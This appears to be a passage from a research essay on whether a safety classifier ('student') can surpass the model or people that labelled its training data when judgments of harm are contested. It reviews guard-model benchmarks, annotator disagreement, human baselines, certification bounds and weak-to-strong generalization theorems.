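Experiments on GuardZoo indirectly show how much the common reading mattered. Eight existing guards had F1 scores between 25 and 80. After training on part of the relabeled data, all eight scored between 89.8 and 91.4. Guards that had seemed far apart in ability scored nearly the same after learning the same reading, though training also familiarized them with the kinds of text in the test.

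Scores also depend on the texts in a benchmark. Mo and colleagues held ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation out of training and tested four of the retrained guards on them. F1 ranged from 37 to 66, even though the gold labels now followed the same 15 categories as the training data. Putting two benchmarks under one policy doesn't make them interchangeable, and differences between the prompts probably explain part of the contrast between ToxicChat and Aegis in the Qwen3Guard results.

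Some image benchmarks isolate the policy's effect on the label, because their designers have the same picture labelled under several policies. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, had people label one set of images under five written policies. The share of unsafe images ran from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the most restrictive, which forbids even a picture of a kiss. Those two policies are deliberately extreme, so real platforms would probably differ less.

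*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 28 policies based on more realistic settings, such as medical education, journalism and family-safe platforms. Of its 265 images, 262 were acceptable under one combination of policies and forbidden under another. The researchers favored images near policy boundaries, so this proportion doesn't show how common contested images are. They also tested whether guards changed their verdict correctly when the policy changed. One specialized guard had an average F1 of 59 but scored only 3 out of 100 on this test, so it could often match the labels without following the policy that produced them.

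### Whether a written policy settles the matter

If benchmarks disagree because their policies differ, a natural remedy is to label everything by a single written policy. Explicit rules seem to help, as they did when Röttger and colleagues gave raters detailed guidelines.

Suleymanov and colleagues also found fairly close agreement on chatbot responses. Three annotators applied the MLCommons policy to 850 responses in nine sets, most of them produced by different methods of tricking a chatbot, and kappa averaged 0.786. Two of the sets have a kappa of 1 only by convention, because the annotators gave every response in them the same label. Chance agreement is then 100%, which makes kappa zero divided by zero. The other seven sets average about 0.72.

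Agreement was lowest, at 0.475, for an attack that hints at a harmful request without stating it. All three annotators gave the same label to only 64 of those 100 responses. The policy leaves annotators much to decide. For instance, it forbids responses that "enable" a crime, and defines enabling as giving information beyond common knowledge. Annotators then have to judge what is common knowledge, and a chemist and a schoolteacher may disagree about that.

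Permissions leave less room for such judgments. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three security experts whether an AI agent was authorized to take an action, such as issuing a refund. The experts based their answers on a written policy and a record of who had approved what. All three agreed on 186 of 200 cases, for a kappa of 0.91. Discussion of the other 14 changed the majority label in 3.

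The two studies differ in their tasks, annotators and mix of cases, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the permission rules were better written. Annotators can check whether an approval is on record, but the harm in a chatbot's answer depends partly on what someone might do with it. The comparison suggests only that people can agree closely when a rule refers to facts they can look up.

Even then, some cases remain unresolved. Jing and colleagues translated the experts' labels into formal rules, which reproduced 198 of the 200 labels. In the other two cases, the experts considered the action authorized, but the formal rules were stricter about who had issued the approval and could not determine whether the action was authorized. People also misapply clear rules. In the image benchmark by Song and colleagues, a fixed rule computed each label from recorded facts about the picture, and people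 who judged the images without seeing those labels matched them 88% to 90% of the time.

Someone also has to choose the policy and often interpret it before labeling starts. For CourtGuard, Suleymanov and colleagues condensed the 53-page MLCommons standard into five pages and added OpenAI's policy. On one benchmark, this addition raised the system's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.7%, so the gold labels fit the two policies together better than the MLCommons policy alone. A platform that had adopted only the MLCommons policy would have no reason to prefer those labels.

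## What "surpassing a supervisor" can mean when the standard is disputed

Calling a student a better judge of harm than its supervisor implies a standard that either could fail to meet. There are at least six candidates for that standard.

| Standard | Is "better" well defined? | What would show it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about harm that holds whatever anyone thinks | Yes, if such facts exist | Nothing directly, since nobody can look the fact up | How to find out who is right |
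| A written policy, correctly applied | Yes, for texts that the policy settles | Careful review of the texts on which student and supervisor differ | Whether the policy is a good one |
| The majority verdict of a named population | Yes, apart from ties | A poll | The minority, and everyone's reasons |
| The full spread of that population's verdicts | Yes, given a scoring rule | A larger poll, and a student that predicts percentages | What to do about a text that splits opinion |
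| What the supervisor would say after reflection | Only if reflection settles on an answer | The supervisor reviews the disputed texts and takes back its own labels | Flaws in the supervisor's values |
| Measured consequences | Yes, for a chosen outcome and period | A trial comparing moderation by student and supervisor | Harms that nobody measures |

The belief that some texts are harmful whatever anyone thinks of them is close to moral realism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* describes as the view that some moral truths are independent of human practices and thinking. If that belief is right, every text has an *oracle label*, a true label that exists even if nobody can observe it. Part of harm is ordinary fact, such as whether a recipe for poison would work, which a chemist can check. The moral part is harder to check, and many philosophers think it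 has no independent test like comparing a forecaster's record with the weather. People also distrust deference to moral experts, though they defer to experts on many other subjects. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains this distrust by likening moral deference to deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. A high score against gold labels would not remove the distrust, because the labels come from other people's judgments.

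A written policy is easier to check, and labelers sometimes depart from theirs. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) examines the toxicity scorer that Google's Jigsaw unit is closing at the end of 2026. Jigsaw's published definition covers comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but its instructions to annotators accepted either condition alone. A student that required both would follow the definition better than the annotators did, but it would lose points when scored against gold labels made under the same instructions. Policies also have gaps. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) lists cases that its rating instructions left open, including satire, quotations of toxic text, and rudeness toward a hateful group such as Nazis. Neither student nor supervisor can apply the policy correctly to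 such a text until someone fills the gap.

For toxicity, Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be no correct label, and that the share of raters who call a comment toxic may simply be the likelihood that it is toxic. If so, the natural target is the spread of verdicts. A student can predict "60%", which a single supervisor answering yes or no can't do, so the student starts with an advantage. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) add in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* that such a target assumes the raters resemble the system's eventual users and that rater error hasn't distorted the shares.

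A supervisor's label can be wrong by its own standard if the supervisor would retract it on reflection. If the annotators in the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues had reviewed a student's labels along with their own, the labels they retracted would have counted in the student's favor. The review would have to hide who gave each label, since people may move toward an answer once they know it came from a colleague or a capable model. What reflection means is less clear when the supervisor is a model, because longer reasoning might correct a mistake or might lead the model to another interpretation.

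Even if the standard is a measured consequence, somebody has to choose which outcome to measure. Jigsaw's definition tied toxicity to people leaving a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them. A classifier could therefore get better at predicting who will leave while getting worse at finding abuse.

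### The majority advantage

Suppose 60% of a population would call each comment in a test set harmful, and the gold label is the majority verdict. A person drawn at random would match the gold label 60% of the time on average, while a model that always outputs the majority verdict would score 100%. The model is better than a typical person at predicting the majority opinion, but it might have learned nothing else about harm.

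A student model can match the majority's judgment better than a single rater does when many raters share the labeling. If each text in a large training set has one label from a different person, the student trains on similar texts with conflicting labels, and the majority's answer fits most of those labels. If one person labels every text, that person's departures from the majority don't average out, although the student may already have learned public opinion during pretraining.

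*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) provides a real case. In the study, 555 Americans each rated 50 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9. Across all 555 scenarios, GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average rating than any participant's ratings were. The least accurate of three later models beat 96% of the participants.

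The prompt asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating, while each participant gave a personal rating. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people rate appropriateness according to what they believe the shared norm is. That is plausible for job interviews but less so for harm, because a rater can call a slur harmful while knowing that most people would not object to it. Some of GPT-4.5's estimates of average opinion were also far off. It estimated 2.7 for reading in church, which people rated 6.4 on average.

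Some measures favor a model that sides with the majority. In *Learn2Agree*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on medical data for which they had no objective truth. They divided the model's average agreement with the annotators by the annotators' average agreement with one another, and took a ratio above 1 to mean that the model was better than the average annotator. In the 60% example, two random people agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and the majority model agrees with a random person 60% of the time. If we use raw agreement instead of their kappa-based measure, the ratio is about 1.15, whichever side is right about the comment.

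A majority can still be good evidence. If 101 people each had an independent 60% chance of getting a fact right, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. But this holds only if the votes are separate attempts to answer the same question, which they aren't if the 40% who disagree with the majority are following a more lenient policy.

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a sport without points or judges, in which the team that plays best is champion. One team relies on speed, others on direction or spin. Everyone can acknowledge that the team with the largest and loudest following is the "effective" champion. Supporters of the other teams still deny that it plays best, and its popularity gives them no reason to change their minds.

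### How researchers made human baselines

Claims that a model surpasses people depend on how researchers turn people's answers into a score. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined this in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language understanding tasks. The best systems had beaten the human score on six of them. On eight of the tasks, the human score came from a majority vote among four or five people. On another, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it was the average of individual scores. If five people are each independently right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, so a system scoring 65% would beat the individuals but lose to the majority.

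The comparisons were uneven in other ways too. On seven tasks, people answered between 3% and 40% of the test items, while systems answered all of them. Pay on one task averaged $3.60 an hour. Some gold labels were plainly wrong. For example, on an item about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" was labeled correct and "The object's mass" incorrect.

Other gold labels were open to dispute. At a conference in Copenhagen, 25 participants answered six items from the word-meaning task, and the majority contradicted the gold label on three. Declerck and colleagues also describe an earlier study that kept only items on which five annotators agreed. This shifted the comparison between people and systems by an average of more than 3 points in people's favor. On some tasks, systems did worse on these items than on the full test set, which suggests that they had learned quirks of the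 data.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence either that models had superhuman ability or that people were still better. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, but a stronger model doesn't fix a badly made baseline. The same problems arise in weak-to-strong comparisons whenever the supervisor is a person, because the supervisor's score may come from one hurried worker or from a panel.

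### Applying a reading and choosing one

Suppose a supervisor means to flag every insult aimed at a particular person but misses the sarcastic ones. A student that catches them applies the supervisor's standard more accurately. Another student might apply a different standard that treats sarcasm between friends as harmless. Either student can outscore the supervisor if the gold labels agree with that student's labels.

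Measurement theory in the social sciences makes the same distinction. In *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) separate debates about what a concept should cover from debates about whether an instrument measures it correctly. In their example, researchers count phrases that demean social groups. A member of one group might object that the list of demeaning phrases omits calling disabled people "inspirational", while an auditor might find a bug that drops some phrases from the total. Fixing the bug would not address the objection. Wallach and colleagues want users, policymakers and marginalized communities to join the debate about coverage, which is difficult when the choice is hidden in annotation guidelines or scoring rules.

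*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani et al., 2026) tested how much the choice of definition changes a language model's labels. Three models labeled the same texts under competing published definitions and, as a control, under versions of some definitions that were reworded without changing the rules. Switching between definitions of protest changed 40% to 47% of the labels, depending on the model, while rewording changed 6% to 12%. For hate speech, switching definitions changed 3% to 5% of the labels and rewording changed 1% to 2%.

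The hate speech figures look small partly because hardly any of the texts counted as hate speech under any definition. One model, Gemma 4, flagged about 2 of the 600 texts under the strictest definition and about 17 under the loosest, so nearly all the texts it flagged under the loosest definition were contested.

In one of the protest texts, nurses picketed a hospital at the start of a strike. A 2021 codebook counts this as a protest, but its 2024 successor excludes labor strikes. All three models changed their label to match, which did not make any of them better or worse at classifying protests.

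The study also offers a way to detect when a model misapplies a definition, without deciding which definition is right. One definition of assassination includes failed attempts, and another is identical except that the target must die. Any text that meets the narrower definition must also meet the broader one. Yet models did not include 4.5% to 9.6% of the texts under the broader definition that they included under the narrower one. For each of these texts, at least one of the two labels is wrong, whichever definition a researcher prefers.

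### Error, stipulation or several right answers

Whether a student model's departure from its supervisor's reading can count as an improvement depends on what it means to disagree about harm. On one view, there is a true answer and disagreement is error. Mamaev and colleagues observe that machine learning studies that relabel a dataset tend to present the new labels as corrections. Wang and colleagues describe methods that estimate how each annotator departs from the truth and account for this in training.

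This view suits the item about the object's mass, and disagreement alone can't refute it, because people also disagree about plain facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have used moral disagreement to argue both for and against realism. But a method that infers the truth from raters' labels works only if their errors scatter around the truth, and a misreading that most raters share doesn't average out.

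Another view is that a benchmark's standard is a chosen definition that doesn't have to match any further truth. *How we do things with words* (2019), a guide to analyzing text as social and cultural data, holds that social and cultural concepts have no absolute ground truth. It gives the example of a hate speech study that took its definition from a statement by a European human rights court. Mamaev and colleagues likewise write that the correct definition depends on what a researcher wants to estimate. On this view, a student model surpasses its supervisor by following the chosen definition more closely than the supervisor does.

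When a guideline stipulates what counts as harmful, it is easy to test whether a model applies that definition more accurately than its supervisor, but this is a smaller claim than being a better judge of harm. Guerdan and colleagues imagine a guideline that calls a comment derogatory if it contains any word from a fixed list. Every comment then has exactly one correct label, and a simple search program would get them all right, but a badly made list would still give misleading results. A critic who calls the list bad must have some idea of derogatory speech that goes beyond the guideline's definition.

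Stipulation also fails as a test of improvement if the supervisor supplies the gold labels, because the supervisor then automatically scores 100%. Hartmann and colleagues found a similar loop in toxicity research. Perspective's scores served as both the training labels and the answer key for the same models, so models that copied its errors scored well. Those scores could also change without notice. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed as a result.

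On a third view, several answers can be correct. Guerdan and colleagues give the example "William is such a Cheesehead!", which an American may hear as a fond name for a Green Bay Packers fan and a Dutch person as a wartime slur. They propose giving credit for any answer that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. In their simulation, scoring against a single gold label understated performance, and the gap grew with the share of ambiguous items. This result is nearly true by definition, since accepting more answers can hardly lower a score.

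On yes-or-no questions, the proposal removes contested items from the comparison, because student and supervisor both get credit for either answer. A student could also get credit for applying a strict policy to an insult against one referee and a lenient policy to the same insult against another, even though it follows neither policy consistently. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) goes further and treats every hate speech annotation as a valid expression of the annotator's perspective. Taken literally, this means that no annotation can be a mistake, even a slip, so a student can't surpass its supervisor.

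The "Cheesehead" example may not require several truths, since knowing who said it to whom could settle the matter. Insults aimed at Nazis are a harder test, because two people can know all the facts and still disagree. Gallie argued that disputes of this kind, over concepts such as art and democracy, can be genuine, with respectable reasons on each side, even though no argument settles them.

Raters who disagree about harm sometimes mean different things by the word, as when one considers harm to herself and another considers harm to other people. Gallie argues that rivals share a concept if they all accept the same exemplar, an original model of how the thing is done, and differ over which of its features matter most. He was writing about valued achievements, so harm fits only by analogy, but a credible death threat might serve as a shared exemplar.

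### Surpassing under every defensible reading

A claim of improvement can be sound despite these disputes if it holds whichever reading of the standard is right. To test this, evaluators can list defensible readings and score both models under each. The student surpasses the supervisor if it scores at least as well under every reading on the list and better under at least one.

With two readings and a yes-or-no task, simple arithmetic shows where the improvement has to come from. Among the items on which student and supervisor differ, let *g* be the student's net gain where the readings agree, meaning the items it gets right minus the items the supervisor gets right. On the contested ones, let *t* be the number on which the student sides with reading A minus the number on which it sides with reading B. Then:

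student's lead under A = g + t

student's lead under B = g − t

The student surpasses the supervisor only if *g* is positive and at least as large as *t*, ignoring the sign of *t*. Contested items can't establish the improvement here, but they can undo it. (With three or more readings they can also help, because most of the readings may side with the student on each item.)

Suppose a student and its supervisor differ on 20 of 100 texts. A strict and a lenient reading agree on 8 of these, and the student is right on 7 of them and the supervisor on 1, so *g* is 6. If the student matches the lenient reading on 8 of the other 12 texts and the strict one on 4, it leads by 10 under the lenient reading and by 2 under the strict one. It surpasses its supervisor because it leads under both. A second student with the same *g* matches the lenient reading on all 12. It leads by 18 under that reading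 but trails by 6 under the strict one, so neither it nor the supervisor surpasses the other. A test that used only lenient gold labels would rate the second student higher than the first.

On ToxicChat, LlamaGuard 4 beat JailJudge under the original labels and lost to it under the labels from the CourtGuard audit. If both sets of labels are defensible, neither guard surpasses the other. One can still be more useful, since a company that has settled on one policy can reasonably choose the guard that follows it better.

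The definition depends on which readings are on the list. With a single reading, it reduces to ordinary accuracy. If the list contained a reading and its exact opposite, no student could surpass its supervisor, because any lead under one would be an equal deficit under the other. Whoever compiles the list has to exclude absurd readings without excluding those that are only inconvenient.

Guerdan and colleagues ask for "reasonable" interpretations but leave the evaluator to judge what is reasonable. Appointing moral experts would not avoid the problem, because, as the philosopher Cholbi argues, the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory. Many guard models accept a policy in the prompt, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that this lets whoever writes the policy choose the standard. They would rather have affected communities help define toxicity through an open, documented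 process. They think this process can be legitimate without consensus, as long as it records systematic disagreement between groups instead of averaging it away.

An open process would still have to reject some proposals. Gallie's exemplar suggests a minimum test: reject any reading under which a credible death threat is harmless. This would exclude the exact opposite of a sensible policy but admit both readings of "That referee is a clown", as it probably should. Whoever draws up the list of readings should also publish it before scoring the models, because removing a reading afterward can turn an unranked pair into a reported success.

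## What can be proved about surpassing without an agreed truth

Scoring two models under a list of readings requires a set of labels for each reading. Several researchers have tried to prove without such labels that a model is better than the people or models that labeled its data. Each proof assumes something about the labelers' mistakes or about what the trained model can learn. Those assumptions are plausible when mistakes are scattered slips, but they can fail when labelers follow different policies.

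### Certifying a model from raters' agreement

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) assumes that every item has an oracle label that nobody can see. Its method is meant to show that a model matches this label more often than the average rater, meaning a rater drawn at random from the pool. It uses only the raters' and the model's labels to compute an upper limit on the average rater's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the raters' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average rater.

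The upper limit comes from the fact that two raters who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu, Walder and Xu assume that raters are positively correlated: when one rater is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. Two raters are then both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies, which gives:

agreement of raters *i* and *j* ≥ accuracy of *i* × accuracy of *j*

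Averaged over all pairs, the right-hand side becomes the square of the average accuracy. Therefore:

average rater's accuracy ≤ √(mean pairwise agreement)

If the mean agreement is 81%, for example, the average rater is right at most 90% of the time. The mean includes each rater paired with themselves. These pairs always agree, which makes the limit looser when there are few raters. The researchers also compute an approximate limit without these pairs.

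For the lower limit, they compare the model with the raters' aggregated label, such as a majority vote. Where the aggregated label is right, a model that agrees with it is right too. Where it is wrong, they assume that the model gives the correct label at least as often as any particular wrong one. The model then gains at least as much from correct answers on those items as it is wrongly credited with for repeating the error, so:

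model's accuracy ≥ model's agreement with the aggregated label

For yes-or-no labels, this assumption means that the model is right on at least half of the items that the majority gets wrong.

Xu, Walder and Xu checked both assumptions on tasks with known answers. Ten crowd workers named the most common color in each of 100 images of 20 to 40 objects, and workers did the same for shapes on another 100 images. On colors, raters were right 83.6% of the time overall and 85.0% of the time when another given rater was right. On shapes, they were right 54.2% and 58.6% of the time. The researchers also trained a stronger and a weaker object detector for each task. Both detectors were always right on the color images that the aggregated label got wrong. On the equivalent shape images, the stronger one was right 89.5% of the time and the weaker one 57.9%. These percentages are consistent with 17 and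 11 correct answers on only 19 images.

They then used public language datasets with no known oracle labels. The task in SST-2 is to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. SST-5 has the same task on a five-step scale, and the task in SNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | Test items | Raters per item | Upper limit for the average rater | Best model's agreement with the aggregated label |
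|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 3 | 0.960 | 0.971 |
| SNLI | 10,000 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.919 |
| SST-5 | 2,210 | 3 | 0.790 | 0.591 |

The best models on SST-2 and SNLI passed. The reported confidence that this result isn't an accident of which items were in the test is up to 0.62 for SST-2 and 0.9999 for SNLI. Those scores use the approximate limits (0.939 for SST-2 and 0.879 for SNLI), which are lower than the proved limits in the table. With the proved limits, the same formula gives about 0.7 for SNLI and no positive confidence for SST-2.

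A high confidence score is also not evidence that the assumptions hold. The object detectors learned from generated images, presumably with correct labels, so there was no particular reason for them to make the same mistakes as the raters. But a harm classifier usually learns from labels made by people or other models, and it may well repeat their mistakes.

### Two camps of raters

An example shows how the certificate can fail. Suppose 100 raters judge whether texts are harmful. On 60% of the texts, they all agree and are right. On the other 40%, which are contested, 55 raters apply reading A without error, 45 apply reading B without error, and the two readings give opposite labels.

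The mean pairwise agreement is:

0.6 + 0.4 × (0.55² + 0.45²) = 0.802

The upper limit for the average rater is the square root of this, about 0.896. On every contested text, the majority follows reading A, so a model that copies the majority always agrees with the aggregated label. Its lower limit is therefore 1.0, and it qualifies as better than the average rater under this method. With 1,000 texts, the confidence score would exceed 0.999.

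Whether the model really is better depends on which reading is right.

| | Accuracy if reading A is right | Accuracy if reading B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the majority | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average rater | 0.82 | 0.78 |

If reading B is right, the certified model is 18 points worse than the average rater. The upper limit is still correct, since 0.78 is below 0.896, and the raters still satisfy the assumption behind it. But the assumption about the model fails. The model shares the majority's errors, so it is wrong on all of the 40% of texts that the majority gets wrong.

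The rating data can't show this, because the raters' labels and the model's labels are the same in both columns of the table and only the unseen oracle labels differ. Collecting more ratings would make the estimates more precise and raise the confidence score without making the certificate any more likely to be true. A model that followed reading B throughout would agree with the aggregated label on only 60% of the texts, so it would get no certificate even if reading B were right and the model made no mistakes.

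The problem also arises when raters don't split into two such distinct groups, as real raters rarely do. If a model reproduces the majority verdict exactly, the second assumption holds only if the majority is never wrong. If the safety experts in DICES were right in even some of their disagreements with the crowd's majority, a model that copied the majority's verdicts perfectly would violate the assumption.

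Xu, Walder and Xu recommend collecting a small set of oracle labels to test the assumptions where possible. This is good advice for counting shapes, but whoever supplies the oracle label for a contested text has to choose between reading A and reading B, a choice the certificate was supposed to make unnecessary. The same problem arises in one of the uses they raise, deciding whether courts should leave sentencing to an algorithm.

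No model in the example can beat the average rater under both readings. The raters make no mistakes on the agreed texts, so a model can only beat them on the contested ones. Even a model that is right on all the agreed texts must side with A on more than 55% of the contested texts to beat the average rater under reading A, and on less than 55% to beat the average rater under reading B. A model that copies the majority could do better than the average rater under both readings only if the raters mislabeled more than 30% of the agreed texts.

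### The student as a projection

A second line of theory compares a student directly with the supervisor that trained it. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved that under certain conditions the student must end up closer to the truth than its supervisor, and quantified the improvement.

Their models give each item a score, such as 0.8 for "probably harmful", and the error is the mean squared difference from the target's scores. Training selects the student from a fixed class of possible students, choosing the one whose scores are closest to the supervisor's. The class has to be convex, meaning that any blend of two possible students is also a possible student. This is true if training adjusts only a model's final linear layer, a common shortcut. The class must also contain the target, a condition called realizability. The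 supervisor can be anything. Under these conditions:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Here *misfit* is the mean squared difference between the student's scores and the supervisor's. The larger the misfit, the more the student improves on the supervisor's labels.

The proof is geometric. Think of each model as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the mean squared difference between their scores. The student is the point in its class nearest to the supervisor, or in other words the supervisor's projection onto the class. Now take a small step of size *t* from the student toward the target. Convexity keeps the step inside the class, so the step can't bring us closer to the supervisor. The squared distance to the supervisor after the step is:

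misfit − 2*t* × *c* + *t*² × (student's error)

The number *c* is the average, over all items, of (target − student) × (supervisor − student). If *c* were positive, a small enough step would reduce the distance, so *c* must be zero or negative. Geometrically, the angle at the student between the target and the supervisor is at least 90 degrees. Expanding the supervisor's error in the same way gives:

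supervisor's error = student's error + misfit − 2*c*

Because *c* is not positive, the supervisor's error is at least the sum of the student's error and the misfit. When the angle is 90 degrees, the two are equal, which is Pythagoras' theorem.

In experiments on synthetic data, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. On real data, where the conditions hold only roughly, Charikar and colleagues found the same general pattern for molecular properties and essay grades. But the limit on the student's error, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit, could be far off. For one supervisor on one molecular dataset, the limit was −0.89, even though a squared error cannot be negative, and the student's actual error was 1.39. The paper's more general theorem allows for such discrepancies by adding error terms for a target outside the class and for limited training data.

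### Several readings at once

Charikar and colleagues had a single target in mind, but their proof works for any target in the class because the trained student does not depend on which target is chosen. The inequality therefore holds for every reading that the student could represent. Whenever there is any misfit, the same student surpasses its supervisor in squared error under each of those readings, and nobody has to decide which reading is right.

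For example, suppose one comment says "That referee is a clown" and a reply quotes the insult to object to it. None of the possible students can tell quotation from insult, so each gives both comments the same score. The supervisor scores the comments 0.9 and 0.3, so the closest student scores both 0.6, with a misfit of 0.09. The table compares the supervisor and this student under three readings. For accuracy, a comment is called harmful if its score is above 0.5.

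| Reading | Target scores | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: any insult is harmful, even quoted | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 50% | 100% |
| Lenient: mild insults to officials are harmless | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 50% | 0% |
| Contextual: an insult is harmful unless quoted to object | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 100% | 50% |

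Under both the strict and the lenient reading, the student's squared error is lower than the supervisor's by 0.09, exactly the misfit. Both readings treat the two comments the same way, but the supervisor treated them differently, and the student removed that difference. Supporters of both readings can accept this as an improvement, but it doesn't settle their dispute.

The contextual reading is outside the class because no student can represent it. Under that reading, the supervisor was right to treat the comments differently, and the student removed a distinction that mattered. The guarantee covers only the readings a student can represent, and these may not include the most careful ones.

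If the supervisor had been consistent and scored both comments 0.3, a student could have matched those scores exactly, leaving no misfit and no gain under any reading. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, point out that a student will copy a supervisor this way when the supervisor is within the student's class. A large language model can probably represent many written harm policies, so if its supervisor applies one of them without mistakes, this kind of training will reproduce that policy, however bad it is.

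Misfit alone isn't evidence of improvement, either. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the supervisor had the better internal representation of the data, misfit measured how much worse the student was than its supervisor. A small guard model trained by a much larger labeler could likewise have the worse representation, so its disagreements with the labeler need checking before anyone counts them as corrections.

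### Why the guarantee may not apply to yes-or-no labels

Under the lenient reading, both comments in the example are harmless. The student is closer to that reading than the supervisor is in squared error, but its accuracy is zero, compared with the supervisor's 50%. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. Lowering the first score from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the squared error, but the comment still counts as harmful. Raising the second from 0.3 to 0.6 adds less squared error than the first change removes, but it turns a correct label into a wrong one.

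Yes-or-no classifiers also don't form a convex class, because a blend of "harmful" and "harmless" is neither. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the theorem to probabilities and to cross-entropy, the usual loss function for training classifiers. To avoid requiring a convex class, they let the student blend the outputs of several final layers, which leaves an error term that shrinks as the number of layers grows. The usual training objective treats the student's and the supervisor's probabilities differently, and they swapped the roles of the two. The guarantee is still about the loss, and they state that a link between misfit and accuracy is not theoretically guaranteed.

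They tested the extension with GPT-2 as the supervisor and larger GPT-2 models as students. The students had a lower loss than the supervisor on all four language datasets, but the improvement was smaller than the misfit. One important reason was that the students couldn't fully represent the target. They left out a fifth dataset, of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, because in earlier experiments no model seemed to do better than chance on it. The tests therefore provide little evidence about contested harm labels.

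Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped the requirements that the class be convex and contain the target. They imagine repeating the whole training process with a somewhat different supervisor each time. On average over those repetitions, the student is guaranteed to do at least as well as its supervisor if its predictions equal the average prediction of the supervisors that could have produced that student. Otherwise, the inequality contains an extra term that can cancel the gain.

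This result also holds for any target, including readings the student cannot represent. But averaging supervisors removes only their differences from one another. If every supervisor that could have trained the student is too lenient, their average is too lenient as well, as with human raters in Chew and colleagues' model.

### When the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) deals directly with class labels and helps explain which mistakes a student corrects. In its theory, each text has neighbors, such as its paraphrases. Suppose the supervisor mislabels a text but labels many of its neighbors correctly. A student that tends to give neighbors the same label would then have to get many of them wrong to copy the mistake. It does better by ignoring the mistake, even when scored against the supervisor's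 own labels.

Which texts are neighbors depends on how the student represents text. Lang and colleagues describe a supervisor that labels a document positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule perfectly and learn nothing more, but one built on a pretrained model of sentence meaning improves on it.

Disagreements over policy tend to produce mistakes that have no correctly labeled neighbors. If a supervisor accidentally marks one joke about a referee as harmful, hundreds of similar jokes with the right label can outweigh the mistake. But if its policy forbids all such jokes and the lenient reading is right, the similar jokes are mislabeled too, and the student is likely to copy those labels. If the strict reading is right, the same labels contain no mistakes. Whether this theory predicts a correction therefore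 depends on which reading is used to define the true labels.

Comparing several supervisors doesn't remove the problem. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies students that learn from a weighted mix of supervisors, using squared error and a linear learning rule. In the simplest case, the student inherits the part of a supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. Disagreements among the supervisors show how their errors differ, but they don't reveal an error that all of them share.

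Li and Cai constructed two worlds that look identical to anyone without correct labels. The texts, the supervisors' scores and the resulting students are the same, and only the target differs. Training on the first supervisor's scores raises the mean squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. The supervisor's scores contain a pattern that the student can't represent. Losing that pattern raises the error in the first world, where the pattern is part of the target, and lowers it in the second. Any method for predicting whether training will help must be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, even with unlimited unlabeled data.

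This doesn't contradict Charikar and colleagues' guarantee, because in both worlds the target lies outside the student's class, but it means the guarantee can't be extended to such targets without further information. Li and Cai show that a limited number of correct labels can provide that information, and that more are needed when the gain or loss is small. Those labels have to follow some reading, as with the two camps of raters, and another reading might reverse the answer.

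Other theorems explicitly assume a limit on the supervisor's bias. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that a pretrained student surpasses its supervisor if the supervisor's systematic bias is below a certain bound. But bias is relative to a target, so a lenient supervisor may satisfy this condition under a lenient reading of the harm label and violate it under a strict one.

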